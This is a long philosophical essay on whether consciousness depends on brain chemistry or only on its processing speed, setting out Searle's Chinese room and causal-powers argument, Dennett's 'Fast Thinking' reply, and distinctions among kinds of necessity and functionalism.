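# Whether consciousness needs brain chemistry or only its speed, and what substrate independence would require

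## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Philosophers of mind and neuroscientists both ask whether consciousness depends on the chemistry of the brain. Every creature that we know to be conscious has a nervous system whose cells signal to one another largely by releasing and detecting molecules. Some philosophers and scientists, most famously John Searle, hold that consciousness requires this chemistry or something close to it. Others think the chemistry matters only for the functions it performs, so another material that performed the same functions would also support consciousness. Daniel Dennett suggested that the chemistry may be indispensable, but only because nothing else is fast and compact enough to do a brain's work in time.

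These positions are hard to compare as they stand, because "depends on" and "needs" can mean several things, and so can "the chemistry".

### Consciousness, roles and realizers

Consciousness here means subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste salt or have a toothache. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026), a survey of rival theories, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action, and from self-consciousness, which is a system's awareness of itself as the subject of experience. A machine might have a good deal of access consciousness and no experience at all. Ned Block, the philosopher who drew the distinction between phenomenal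 and access consciousness in the 1990s, said on Sean Carroll's podcast that nobody can define phenomenal consciousness and that one can only point to it. In one of his examples, two people call the same things red, but those things look to one of them the way green things look to the other, and this difference in their experience is what he means by phenomenal consciousness.

A mind's substrate is the physical material and low-level processes in which it exists, neurons in our case and silicon circuits in a hypothetical one. To ask whether the substrate matters, philosophers distinguish a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, which is the physical mechanism that fills it. Block's example is fragility, the role of breaking when struck. Glass fills this role because its molecules lie in no regular order, and cast iron does because tiny cracks run through it. A role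 is multiply realizable when more than one kind of mechanism can fill it.

Functionalism is the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever fills those roles. On this view, pain is, very roughly, the state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and a wish for the pain to stop. Chandaria and colleagues compare mental states to hearts, since anything that pumps the blood is a heart, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. A state's role includes its relations to other inner states as well as to behaviour. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. A functionalist can still count them as in pain, because the damage registers inside them and they want the pain to end.

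Computational functionalism is narrower and riskier than functionalism in general. It holds that carrying out the right computations is sufficient for consciousness. People often treat the two views as one, but a functionalist who is not a computational functionalist can give chemistry a place. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* explains this by analogy with poison. A poison is whatever tends to sicken or kill those who swallow it, so its definition requires a concrete effect but no particular chemical formula. Similarly, a functionalist may require a mind to have concrete effects in the world, or to involve causal relations that are not computational. Chandaria and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks the role of pain includes acting on hormones and on the body's regulation of itself, which is more than processing data.

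No two materials respond alike to every disturbance, as Schwitzgebel notes, so any claim that two systems fill the same role presupposes a level of detail at which to compare them, called the grain of the comparison. In an example Block gave Carroll, people who add on an imagined abacus tend to go wrong by fives, whereas people who add in columns of digits tend to slip when carrying. Both groups are doing sums at a coarse grain, but they are doing different things at a grain fine enough to include the errors.

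Biological naturalism is the family of views on which some biological property is necessary for consciousness, at least under the actual laws of nature. Searle coined the name, but its use has since changed, and Christian de Weerd, in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, finds four current definitions. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, confines consciousness to living systems, though not necessarily to all of them, which makes the question depend on what it is to be alive. The wider definition given first avoids this. Kleiner observes in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems, and the wider definition allows for that possibility because it doesn't require something with the relevant property to be alive.

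The usual rival is substrate independence, the claim that any material able to sustain the right organisation would support consciousness.

### How a neuron signals

A neuron at rest keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane, around 70 thousandths of a volt, with the inside negative. The voltage comes from ions, which are electrically charged atoms or molecules. Sodium ions are much more concentrated outside the cell, and potassium ions inside it. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, protein channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in, which briefly reverses the voltage. Potassium then flows out and restores it. This event is called a spike, or action potential. It lasts about a thousandth of a second at any one point and travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre, because each stretch of membrane that fires sets off the next.

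At the end of the axon, the spike opens a different set of channels, which let calcium into the cell. The calcium causes small packets to fuse with the membrane and release transmitter molecules into the synapse, the narrow gap between one cell and the next. The molecules drift across and bind to receptors, which are proteins on the receiving cell. Some receptors are channels that open almost at once, and the ions that pass through them push the receiving neuron towards or away from firing. Other receptors start a chain of reactions inside the cell, whose effects can last for seconds and sometimes much longer. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin act mostly in this slower way. They often spread well beyond a single synapse and change how readily whole populations of neurons respond.

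All of this takes energy. Brain cells use oxygen to break down glucose and make ATP, the molecule that powers most of the work in a cell. Much of it drives the pumps that push sodium back out of the cell and potassium back in. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest.

Transmitter release, binding at receptors, the slow reactions inside the cell and the production of ATP are all chemical processes, in which molecules bind, change shape or react. The spike is electrical, but ions carry its current instead of the electrons that carry current in a copper wire. These ions pass through proteins that admit one kind of ion and hold back another, which is why neural signalling is usually called "electrochemical". Some synapses use no transmitter and let ions flow directly between cells. "Brain chemistry" therefore covers several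 processes, and someone who thinks consciousness needs it might mean the ions, the transmitters, the slow modulation, the energy supply or all of these.

### Three senses of "necessary"

A claim is metaphysically necessary, the strongest sense of "necessary", if it is true in every possible world, including those with different laws of nature. Someone who thinks that pain is identical to a certain state of neurons, as water is to H₂O, may think that pain without neurons is metaphysically impossible.

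Nomic necessity is weaker, because it concerns only what the actual laws of nature require. A spaceship must stay below the speed of light in this sense, even if other laws would let it go faster. Bradford Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, uses nomic necessity to define a biological requirement, which says that the actual laws make having a biological state necessary for having an experience. He chose this kind of necessity because he wanted to know whether anyone could in principle build a conscious machine, and what people can build depends on the actual laws. He presents the requirement as the claim at the center of the dispute about biology, without defending it.

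The biological requirement is the claim that there is no experience without a biological state. It does not imply that a biological state is ever enough for experience. Biological reductionism, the view that every experience is identical with a biological state, entails the requirement, but so do several views that reject the identity. A dualist may accept the requirement, thinking that experience is something over and above matter but that the laws of our world attach it only to living neurons. Someone else may accept it because they think experience depends partly on neurons and partly on a creature's relations to its surroundings.

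Engineers use "necessary" in a third, looser sense, to mean that nobody can make something work without it using current technology. In 1945 a fast electronic computer needed vacuum tubes, but the transistor removed that need a few years later. Schwitzgebel gives functionalism a limit of roughly this kind when he says that plaster of Paris probably cannot support the causal complexity of humanlike behaviour, however it is arranged. This limit is about what plaster can do, so it doesn't show that flesh is special.

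The laws of physics, and not just practical difficulties, might prevent any material except living tissue from sustaining the organisation that consciousness needs. Saad calls views of this type "tethering" views. His main example is a functionalist who thinks that only a functioning brain can produce the required functional states. This person accepts the biological requirement but can also accept substrate independence as defined above, since any material able to sustain the organisation would do, even if only living tissue is able. The biological requirement and substrate independence can therefore both be true, although they look like opposites. They can also both be false, as in Saad's example of a simulated world whose inhabitants are conscious because of the particular silicon in the computer running it. Their consciousness would depend on the substrate without requiring biology.

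### Three claims about the chemistry

With these distinctions in hand, "consciousness needs brain chemistry" splits into three claims.

The constitutive claim is that the chemistry itself makes a state conscious. On this view, a device that did all the processing a brain does, at the same pace but without the chemistry, would have no experience. The claim cannot sensibly be that chemistry is enough on its own, since, as *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out, only some levels of the brain's processing are conscious, and the rest goes on in neurons too. Block comes close to the constitutive claim but emphasizes mechanisms rather than substances. He told Carroll that neurons might work with other ions, or in some silicon version, and that this would not trouble him if the mechanisms were similar. He said that for Seth, by contrast, the stuff is what counts, though *Peirce's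 revenge on the Chinese Room* places Seth among the intermediate positions, with a view called "substrate flexibility". Block regards a biological condition on consciousness as no less plausible than the computational view, but says he has no really strong evidence for such a condition.

The enabling claim is that consciousness needs a kind of processing that brain chemistry makes possible and other materials cannot provide. On this view, the chemistry matters because it supports that processing. A recent proposal called biological computationalism suggests a similar view. According to a summary published by Research in Estonia (2026), its proponents argue that the standard picture of computation is broken, or at least a bad match for how real brains operate. The enabling claim is true if brains compute in some other way and only living tissue can compute in that way, but each of these conditions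 needs its own evidence.

Dennett's speed claim is that other materials could do the same processing, but not fast enough. This has consequences for consciousness only when combined with the premise that a conscious system must run in real time, meaning fast enough to deal with events around it as they happen.

If someone built a silicon device that did the same processing as a brain, at the same speed and in the same space, it would refute both the speed claim and the enabling claim. It would not refute the constitutive claim, which gives chemistry the deepest role, because defenders of that claim deny that such a device would feel anything, not that people could build one.

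The claim that consciousness requires biology could be true for different reasons. The chemistry itself might be what makes states conscious. Alternatively, consciousness might need certain processing, or a certain processing speed, that no other material could achieve under the laws of nature. Evidence that experience never occurs without biology would not establish which explanation is correct.

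### From "the brain uses it" to "consciousness needs it"

A person's brain uses sodium, calcium and transmitter molecules to add 17 and 25. A pocket calculator does the same sum with transistors, and older machines did it with relays or gears, so addition doesn't need chemistry. Nobody is tempted to conclude here that it does just because brains use chemistry, since calculators exist and we agree that they add.

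Every undisputed case of consciousness is an animal with neurons, so chemistry, organisation and speed always occur together, and studying brains more closely will not by itself separate them. Saad argues that even if scientists found a neural state that accompanied experience in humans without exception, the role that state plays might do so too, and the finding would not show which of the two mattered. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly argues that simulated metabolism and bodily self-regulation differ physically from the real processes, but that this difference alone does not show that biology is necessary.

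The example shows that the inference is bad, but not that consciousness is like adding. Any mechanism that gets from some numbers to their sum has added them. But a computer can simulate a liquid turning into a crystal without anything in the machine freezing, as Block said to Carroll. Block thinks we do not know whether consciousness resembles adding or freezing. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) also leaves open whether consciousness requires the underlying chemistry, because the answer depends on the level of description at which the relevant property is found.

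*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) says that a defender of brain chemistry must explain what the material does that matters for consciousness, since pointing to the material explains nothing. This is a fair demand on the enabling claim and the speed claim. Meeting it creates a problem for the constitutive claim, because once someone names what the chemistry does, a critic can ask whether something else could do it. A defender might reply that no description of a role captures what the chemistry contributes. But then it becomes hard to say why the chemistry counts and the brain's temperature or weight does not, since those are also present in every conscious animal we know.

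## Why did Searle think that brain chemistry matters to the mind?

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, came to his view of brain chemistry through an argument about computer programs. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) attacked what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and that the program explains how human minds work. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out, and supporters of strong AI took such answers as a sign of understanding.

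Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing he can't read. A rule book in English tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to incoming ones, identifying the symbols purely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the incoming symbols as questions about a story and the outgoing ones as answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the same program would do, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

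### From programs to the powers of the brain

The Chinese room is about what a program cannot supply. Chemistry comes in when Searle asks what he has as a reader of English that he lacks in the room. His answer is that he is an organism with a certain chemical and physical structure, and that this structure can cause understanding, perception and learning. He restated the argument several times over the next decade. Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, reproduces a six-step version from Searle's 1982 review "The Myth of the Computer", and Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gave it as a list of axioms and conclusions. The part that concerns the brain comes to this:

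1. Brains cause minds.
2. They do so through specific causal powers, which belong to their neurobiology.
3. Running a program does not by itself give a system those powers.
4. So anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, and it cannot get them just by running a program.

When Searle says that the brain causes mental states, he means that they are features of the brain itself, not something further that it gives off. In a 1982 exchange of letters with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he compared mental states to the liquidity of water. The behaviour of the molecules causes the liquidity, which is also a feature of the molecules taken together. In the same way, neurons cause thirst, which is also a feature of the brain.

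Searle also uses thirst as his example of a specific power. A small molecule called angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and their firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. Searle adds that, as far as anyone knows, every mental event, even a thought about a theorem, comes about through particular neurons firing in particular structures. Computation isn't tied to a particular mechanism in this way, so one could in principle build a computer from old beer cans, wire and windmills.

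In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, the second of his Reith lectures for BBC radio, Searle (1984) asked whether scientists could create a digital computer with thoughts of its own. According to EBSCO's *Minds, Brains, and Science by John R. Searle*, he argued in the book based on the lectures that human thinking involves a grasp of meaning that computers cannot replicate, because they only process symbols. He used beer cans again in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, this time to discuss cocaine. He wrote that cocaine hinders the reabsorption of the transmitter norepinephrine at synapses. He imagined someone arranging beer cans to match the synapses and pelting them with ping-pong balls to match the norepinephrine. No neurobiologist, he said, seriously believes that the cans must therefore be feeling a cocaine high.

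### Milk, sugar and pizza

Searle supports the argument by comparing the mind to other biological processes. A computer can simulate every step of lactation, photosynthesis or digestion, but nobody expects it to produce milk, make sugar or digest food. Searle wrote in 1980 that the mind is also a biological phenomenon, as likely as lactation to depend on the specific biochemistry of its origins. He thinks people who make an exception for the mind are dualists without knowing it, because they treat the mind as something formal with no essential connection to the brain.

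As with Block's simulated crystal, a computational functionalist can still say that minds are more like sums. All of Searle's examples produce a substance or a physical change, so in comparing minds to them he assumes that minds are not like sums. A person also doesn't have to be a dualist to disagree with him. Someone can think that addition can happen in any suitable material without believing that an immaterial substance does the adding.

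Searle uses photosynthesis twice in his 1980 paper, first to illustrate dependence on a specific biochemistry and again to illustrate an open question, whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll's could do the same job. The two uses are consistent. But a biologist could test whether another pigment can replace chlorophyll by checking whether the plant still makes sugar, while consciousness has no product that anyone can collect and weigh.

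### What Searle leaves open

In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that a system other than a brain might be conscious using "a different medium altogether", so long as it could do what brains do. Similarly, aeroplanes fly without feathers, but like birds, they must be able to overcome gravity. Searle was correcting the biologist John Maynard Smith, who had made the easy mistake of reading him as saying that only neurons can be conscious.

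Searle also allowed in 1980 that Martians might have minds although their brains were made of different stuff, and he called this an empirical question. Ten years later he wrote that, for all we know, a thinking machine made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes might be possible, and that whether only biological systems can think was "up for grabs". Whitmer quotes him as saying that we can test empirically whether silicon used to repair a damaged brain could duplicate the electrochemical basis of a mental state. Searle even grants that a digital computer can think, since in his view brains, like almost everything else, can be described as running some program. He denies only that running a program is enough to make something think.

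Searle holds that copying the brain's processing does not guarantee a mind. He thinks a mind also needs some causal power that brains have because of their biology and that silicon may or may not have. So he does not hold the strict constitutive claim that nothing without the chemistry could have experience.

Searle is less open-minded about other materials. He calls stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes the wrong kind of stuff for a mind, and in 1990 he thought it scientifically out of the question that his own computers could give off consciousness the way they give off heat and noise. It's hard to see how he could know this. If we still don't know which powers produce a mind, he can say that running the right program gives us no reason to think the pipes understand anything, but not that pipes are unsuitable.

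### How well the premises hold up

Few of Searle's opponents dispute that brains cause minds, and Maynard Smith accepted it outright. But the premise is stronger than it looks, because Searle means that what happens inside the brain is enough to cause a mind. Whitmer gives the example of someone who hallucinates a tree. That person can be in the same mental state, in at least one sense, as someone who sees a tree, so the state depends on the brain's operations and not on the tree. People who think that a mind requires a living body, or interaction with an environment, will reject this stronger claim.

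The evidence for specific causal powers is weaker. Angiotensin II makes people thirsty, but the body produces it when blood pressure or fluid runs low, so it also works as a signal. We can't tell from the physiology whether thirst needs that molecule or only something that gets the signal to the right cells. Searle anticipates this objection and asks why the specificity should matter, given that a computer with quite different chemistry could simulate the neurons' firing. His answer, that brains cause mental events by virtue of specific neurobiological processes, repeats the premise without adding support for it.

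Searle relies on the Chinese room to argue that programs are not enough. The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rule book and symbols might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. This is less conclusive than Searle thinks, because something inside a person can have properties that the person lacks, as a heart can weigh 300 grams inside someone who weighs far more. He gives a better answer in his letter to The New York Review of Books, where he argues that the whole system has no more means than the man of attaching meanings to the symbols. His opponents must then explain where the meaning would come from, though his answer doesn't prove that they can't.

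Other critics proposed a program that simulates the firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with a man working a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse and a program tells the man which valves to turn. Once he has turned the right ones, answers in Chinese come out at the far end. Searle finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation copies the formal pattern of the brain's firing but not the causal properties that matter.

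Even if Searle is right that the pipes have no mind, their lack of brain chemistry need not be the reason. He accepts that a program running on real hardware comes with the causal powers of that hardware. The missing factor might be how the parts act on one another, a connection to a body, or how fast the whole system runs.

The Chinese room argument also concerns understanding, which is not the same as experience. Searle's 1980 paper is about intentionality, the property of being about something, and he says in a note that undirected anxiety and depression lack it. By 1990 he was applying the argument to all mental contents, "conscious or otherwise". But a creature that felt only undirected dread would have experience without any of the meanings that the man in the room is missing, so Searle would need a further argument to show that a program cannot produce such experience.

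### Which powers?

Searle's conclusion that any other system that causes a mind must match the brain's causal powers can be read in two ways. If "causal powers" means the power to cause consciousness, the conclusion is true by definition and says almost nothing. Searle admits this, and told The New York Review of Books that he hoped the point sounded tautological "because it is". The conclusion is about chemistry only if "causal powers" means the particular way brains cause consciousness. But then it no longer follows, just as it doesn't follow from the way birds fly that aeroplanes must flap their wings.

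Searle compares the requirement for equivalent causal powers to a requirement on engines. To run a car as fast as a petrol engine does, an electric engine needs at least an equivalent power output, whatever its mechanism. Engineers can measure the output of both engines in the same units, but nobody has a corresponding measure for brains, and Searle never says which of a brain's many causal powers are relevant. Dennett called these powers mysterious. Maynard Smith asked what consciousness could depend on, if not the nature of the units or their arrangement.

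Searle thinks behaviour alone can't show that something has a mind. He accepts that a robot controlled by beer cans could in principle behave exactly like a person without having a mind, just as steam and electric locomotives can pull the same train at the same speed on different principles. He attributes minds to dogs and apes because of their material as well as their behaviour. They have eyes, noses and skin like ours, so we assume they are made of similar stuff inside. This reasoning is sensible for dogs, but it doesn't help us decide whether Martians or silicon chips could have minds.

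Whitmer tries to fill the gap for Searle. He argues that because the parts of a brain act on one another through biochemical electrical currents, another device will have our mental states only if its parts interact electrically in an analogous way. He thinks suitable microchips could do this. But the choice of electricity seems arbitrary. In Searle's waterworks, a man looks up which valves to turn, so one connection doesn't act directly on the next. If water pressure from neighbouring valves opened and closed each valve instead, the pipes would also have parts that acted directly on one another in the brain's pattern. Whitmer would need to explain what is special about electricity to exclude these pipes, and he doesn't. Later writers have proposed more specific biological candidates than Searle did.

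Searle replies that we can know that brains are enough for consciousness before we know how they produce it. In *How to study consciousness scientifically*, Searle (1998) says that the lack of a theory is a challenge for scientists and philosophers but no reason to doubt the fact. He points out that electromagnetism made no sense within Newtonian mechanics, and that nineteenth-century chemistry had no clear way to explain life without a vital force. We now understand the heart well enough to see why its contractions must move the blood, and he guesses that a good theory of the brain would make consciousness seem no more mysterious.

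This is a good answer to anyone who says that brains cannot cause consciousness because nobody can explain how they would. It gives much less support to the claim that brain chemistry matters. People knew that willow bark eased pain long before chemists isolated the ingredient responsible. They were right to trust it, but what they knew didn't tell them which other plants would work or whether a laboratory could make a substitute.

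Searle argues that brains cause consciousness while elbows, livers, television sets and commercial computers do not, so the features that set brains apart from those things must be essential to explaining consciousness. Putting computers on that list assumes an answer to part of the question at issue. The liver is also an awkward example for anyone who wants to stress chemistry, because liver cells, much like neurons, run on ATP, pump sodium out and potassium in, and keep a voltage across their membranes. The most obvious difference between a brain and a liver is how their cells signal to one another, which is at least as much a difference of organisation as of chemistry.

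## What did Dennett reply about speed?

Searle never said which of the brain's causal powers give it a mind. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, thought the powers that matter are those needed to guide a body through the world in real time. On this view, brain chemistry might be indispensable, but only because it is fast. Dennett (1987) argued in *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, that someone can accept this view of brain chemistry and still reject Searle's conclusion about programs.

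### Two propositions that look alike

Dennett suspected that some people accept Searle's conclusion because they confuse it with a claim that is easier to defend. He called the two claims (S), for Searle, and (D), for himself. Slightly reworded, they are:

(S) No computer program could by itself produce mental phenomena with intentional content, which the human brain produces through its particular causal powers.

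(D) No program could make an electronic digital computer control "swift, intelligent, intentional activity" like that of normal human beings, which the human brain controls through its particular causal powers.

(S) is about having thoughts that are about something, while (D) is about controlling what a body does. (D) also excludes just one kind of machine, but (S) applies to a program on any machine. Dennett ignores the trivial reading in which "by itself" describes a program that sits unused on a shelf and can't even add two and two.

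Neither proposition entails the other. If a computer could control a human body perfectly without having a mind, as Searle allows, (S) could be true and (D) false. If running the right program fast enough is all it takes to have a mind, but electronic computers are too slow, then (D) is true and (S) is false. (S) is false in that case because a brain would have a mind by running the program. Dennett thinks this second case may be the actual one. He is not convinced that (D) is true, but he considers it a coherent empirical claim, and he thinks (S), as Searle means it, is incoherent.

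Dennett can therefore defend (D) and still believe in strong AI. In his version of strong AI, the brain's physiology matters only because it provides hardware fast enough for real-time intelligence. If parallel silicon chips turned out to be fast enough too, the physiology would not be essential.

Dennett does concede to Searle that if (D) is true, the right program is not enough for a mind, since it must also run fast enough, and that depends on the hardware. He compares this to President Reagan's missile defence project. Even if programmers could write the right software, the project would not be feasible if the software ran a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile. But Searle thinks that a program would not be enough for a mind at any speed.

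### From a flat brain to a parallel one

Dennett approaches (D) through *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that a flat creature could not be intelligent, because intelligence takes a richly connected brain, and on a flat surface you can't connect five points to one another without some of the wires crossing. Dennett replies that a brain doesn't need crossings. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that a flat machine could, in principle, carry out any computation a computer can. Where two paths meet, the signals can take turns, like cars at traffic lights. There is therefore no limit on how interconnected a flat brain could be, but its signals would spend time waiting.

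The delay matters because a creature has to understand its surroundings quickly enough to look after itself. Dennett emphasises that the speed required is relative. If everything important in the world happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, but in our world the slowed creature would be helpless. He concludes that nothing flat could control behaviour like ours.

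This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because Dennett doesn't estimate how long the signals would be delayed, and a flat brain with much faster parts might make up the lost time. His example shows that a brain's layout affects its speed, but a brain with a slower layout could still be fast enough.

Dennett extends the same reasoning from three dimensions to parallel processing, in which many parts of a system work at once. Almost all computers in 1987 did one thing at a time. They could in principle compute whatever a parallel machine could, but Dennett says they could not recognise patterns or search a memory in a reasonable time, even if signals travelled between their parts at the speed of light. The brain seems to have millions of channels working together. He infers that only a massively parallel processor could control human behaviour, though he presents this as scientifically likely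 rather than proven.

The argument so far does not favour living tissue. Signals travel far faster through electronic circuits than along nerve fibres, so a parallel electronic system might be thousands of times faster than a brain. Dennett's first reason for doubt is an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times the rate of the parallel computers of the day. Computing speed for a given price had increased 100,000-fold in the previous 35 years, so another 35 years at that pace would close the gap. Sejnowski doubted that existing electronic technology could reach 10¹⁵ operations a second, but thought optical computing might. Supercomputers have since passed that rate, so (D) now depends on whether the estimate was far too low.

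### Computing inside the neuron

Sejnowski's figure could be too low if much of the brain's processing happens inside its cells. Dennett asks us to suppose that a neuron does more than add up its inputs, and that its enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, also process information and help determine when it fires. Each neuron would then be a tiny computer made of molecules. A microchip could model what these molecules do, but its components are larger and therefore slower, so it might be too slow to keep up with the neuron.

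A chip could fall behind a neuron even though the neuron's spikes are very slow by electronic standards. The spikes are only the neuron's output, and each one might take a great deal of work to produce. Similarly, a chess player who makes one move an hour can be hard to replace if each move takes an hour of difficult calculation.

Dennett credits a version of this idea to the biologist Jacques Monod, who was impressed by the power of a cell with hundreds or thousands of these molecular devices. But Dennett also mentions two reasons to doubt it. The first is that the molecules may only keep the cell running and play no part in the neuron's processing of information. The second comes from the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, who told him that a neuron could not use its molecules' speed. A spike is a far larger event than a change in a single molecule, so a molecular change could influence a spike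 only if its effects diffused through the cell and were strong enough to matter when they arrived. Llinás thought this would waste all the time saved by using such small parts.

Other neuroscientists were less sure that signals inside a cell could travel only by diffusion, but none offered Dennett a model of an alternative. He calls the argument from molecules "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn".

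Llinás's objection leaves open the possibility that a late result took a lot of computation, and there is time for such a result to affect a neuron that fires a few times a second. But diffusion also mixes the effects of many molecules. If a spike responds only to the mixture, a model could calculate the mixture without tracking individual molecules, and it might easily keep up with the neuron. Dennett's supposition therefore requires the individual molecules to affect the spike in a way that no simpler calculation can reproduce.

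Dennett has another reason, which doesn't depend on enzymes, to think (D) might be true. Scientists know the equations that govern the weather, but the best supercomputers of 1987 could not simulate it accurately in real time, and brains might be just as hard to simulate. This comparison is less helpful than it looks, because an artificial brain only has to do the same job as a brain, not predict what a particular brain will do next, just as an artificial heart doesn't have to reproduce the exact turbulence in someone's left ventricle.

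Dennett recognises that AI researchers are betting on simplifications of this sort. In his example, a team building a system that plans actions replaces vision with a stand-in that gives the planner one of 256 possible reports on the surroundings, or eight bits of information. If the planner works well with so little, it never needed the detail of real vision. The molecular argument for (D) works only if such simplifications fail at every level down to the inside of the neuron.

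### The bet on C-3PO

Despite these doubts, Dennett says that if he ever saw something moving about the world with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the talkative robot in *Star Wars*, he would wager "a considerable sum" that an organic brain was controlling it, on board or from a distance.

This confidence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. Early on, Dennett says it is empirically unlikely that anything except an organic human brain can run the right sorts of programs. But he also says that he isn't convinced of (D), and that his supposition about molecules is not very likely. He adds that it would be foolish to bet against (D) because it might turn out to be true, but people often sensibly bet against things that might be true.

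The bet makes more sense as a judgement about what engineers could build. In 1987, a hidden human operator would have been a much better explanation of a clever robot than a breakthrough in computing, whatever the laws of nature allow. On this reading, brain chemistry would be necessary only for engineering reasons, as vacuum tubes once were. The bet also goes beyond (D), which concerns electronic digital computers. If C-3PO turned out to contain an optical computer, Dennett would lose the bet, but (D) could still be true.

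### Powers that nobody could detect

Dennett contrasts the power to control a body with the causal powers that Searle had in mind, which Dennett thinks nobody could investigate. He first made this complaint in his 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that a program running on suitable hardware can really control an oil refinery, not merely simulate controlling it, and he called such abilities control powers. Searle had told him that a computer could have all the control powers of a human brain and still have no mind, because it might lack some other causal powers. Dennett asked where the physical effects of these other powers would appear. If the powers were physical, other people should be able to detect them, so if only the person who had them could notice them, it was tempting to conclude that they were not physical.

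Dennett added that anything with all the causal powers of oxygen is oxygen. But an artificial brain with all the control powers of a real one might not have all of its causal powers. Searle thinks that some causal powers besides control matter, so the comparison with oxygen doesn't show that he is wrong.

In 1987 Dennett developed the complaint with an example of Searle's. If surgeons opened your head and found silicon chips, you would know from your own experience that chips can produce a mind, but nobody else would. If they found chips in someone else's head, that person's normal behaviour would, on Searle's view, be no reason to think they had a mind. Dennett asks how Searle can then be sure about organic brains. Perhaps left-handed people only behave as though they had minds, and asking them wouldn't help. Searle calls it an empirical question which materials can produce a mind, but Dennett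 finds it a strange one if no two people can ever examine the same evidence.

Searle accused Dennett of behaviourism, roughly the view that having a mind means behaving in the right ways. Dennett replied that he meant "behaviour" in the broad sense scientists use when they speak of the behaviour of hurricanes. It includes everything outsiders can observe inside the body, down to the activity of the gut or RNA. If Searle's causal powers make no difference to any of this, they are as mysterious as the powers Descartes gave to the immaterial soul.

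Searle had already answered part of this charge in 1982, when he compared steam and electric locomotives and said that Dennett concentrated entirely on external effects. This is a reasonable answer about outward behaviour, and Searle can say something similar about what happens inside the body. He thinks mental states are physical features of the brain, and scientists can observe differences between neurons and chips. So he doesn't have to believe in powers with no observable effects.

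But a weaker version of Dennett's charge still holds. The relevant powers might be easy to observe but impossible to identify as the ones that matter to the mind. An engineer who opens up a locomotive can work out which parts make it pull, but a scientist comparing a neuron with a chip would find many differences and, on Searle's view, could not use the whole system's behaviour to work out which of them matter to the mind.

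In 1995, Dennett told The New York Review of Books that *Fast Thinking* had shown all three premises of Searle's argument to be false. Searle reread the chapter and objected that Dennett had treated the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness, when it was meant to show that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously. He also said that Dennett assumes a system that behaves as if it had mental states must have them, which the Chinese room calls into question.

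The second complaint is fair. Dennett shows that it would be hard to tell whether a perfectly behaved robot lacked a mind, but the robot might lack one even if nobody could tell. The first is less convincing, because *Fast Thinking* quotes Searle as saying that a successful robot "might be a total zombie", that is, have no conscious experience. Searle does not discuss speed in his reply. He need not reject (D), because he could accept that only living tissue can control a body quickly enough and still deny that controlling a body is the same as having a mind.

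### From control to consciousness

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett doesn't argue that consciousness depends on speed. He says that consciousness raises serious problems and leaves them for another occasion. His argument for (D) is about controlling behaviour, and someone lying still in a dark room can be fully conscious while controlling very little. He needs a further premise to get from (D) to a claim about consciousness.

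He supplied one seven years later. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (Dennett, 1994), and in almost the same words in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* (Dennett, 1994), he considered several reasons why someone might think a conscious robot impossible. One was that robots are inorganic and that consciousness can exist only in an organic brain. Dennett saw one "respectable, if not very interesting" way to defend this. Perhaps no other material can reproduce the "sheer speed and compactness" of the brain's biochemical processes. A robot without organic tissue might then be too ungainly to perform "some task critical for consciousness". Spelled out, the argument is:

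1. A system is conscious only if it performs a certain task.
2. It can perform the task only if its processing is fast and compact enough.
3. Only organic materials allow processing that fast and compact.
4. So only a system with organic materials in it can be conscious.

The third premise resembles (D), but it excludes every inorganic material, not just electronic computers. The first two are new. Dennett never says what the task is, so nobody can tell how fast a system would have to be to perform it. Traffic limits how long someone can take to cross a busy road, but it's much less clear that feeling a dull ache has a time limit.

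A robot's brain doesn't have to fit inside its body, as Dennett recognised when he allowed for remote control in the bet on C-3PO. Compactness matters mainly because signals take longer to cross a larger machine, so the requirement for compactness is largely another requirement for speed.

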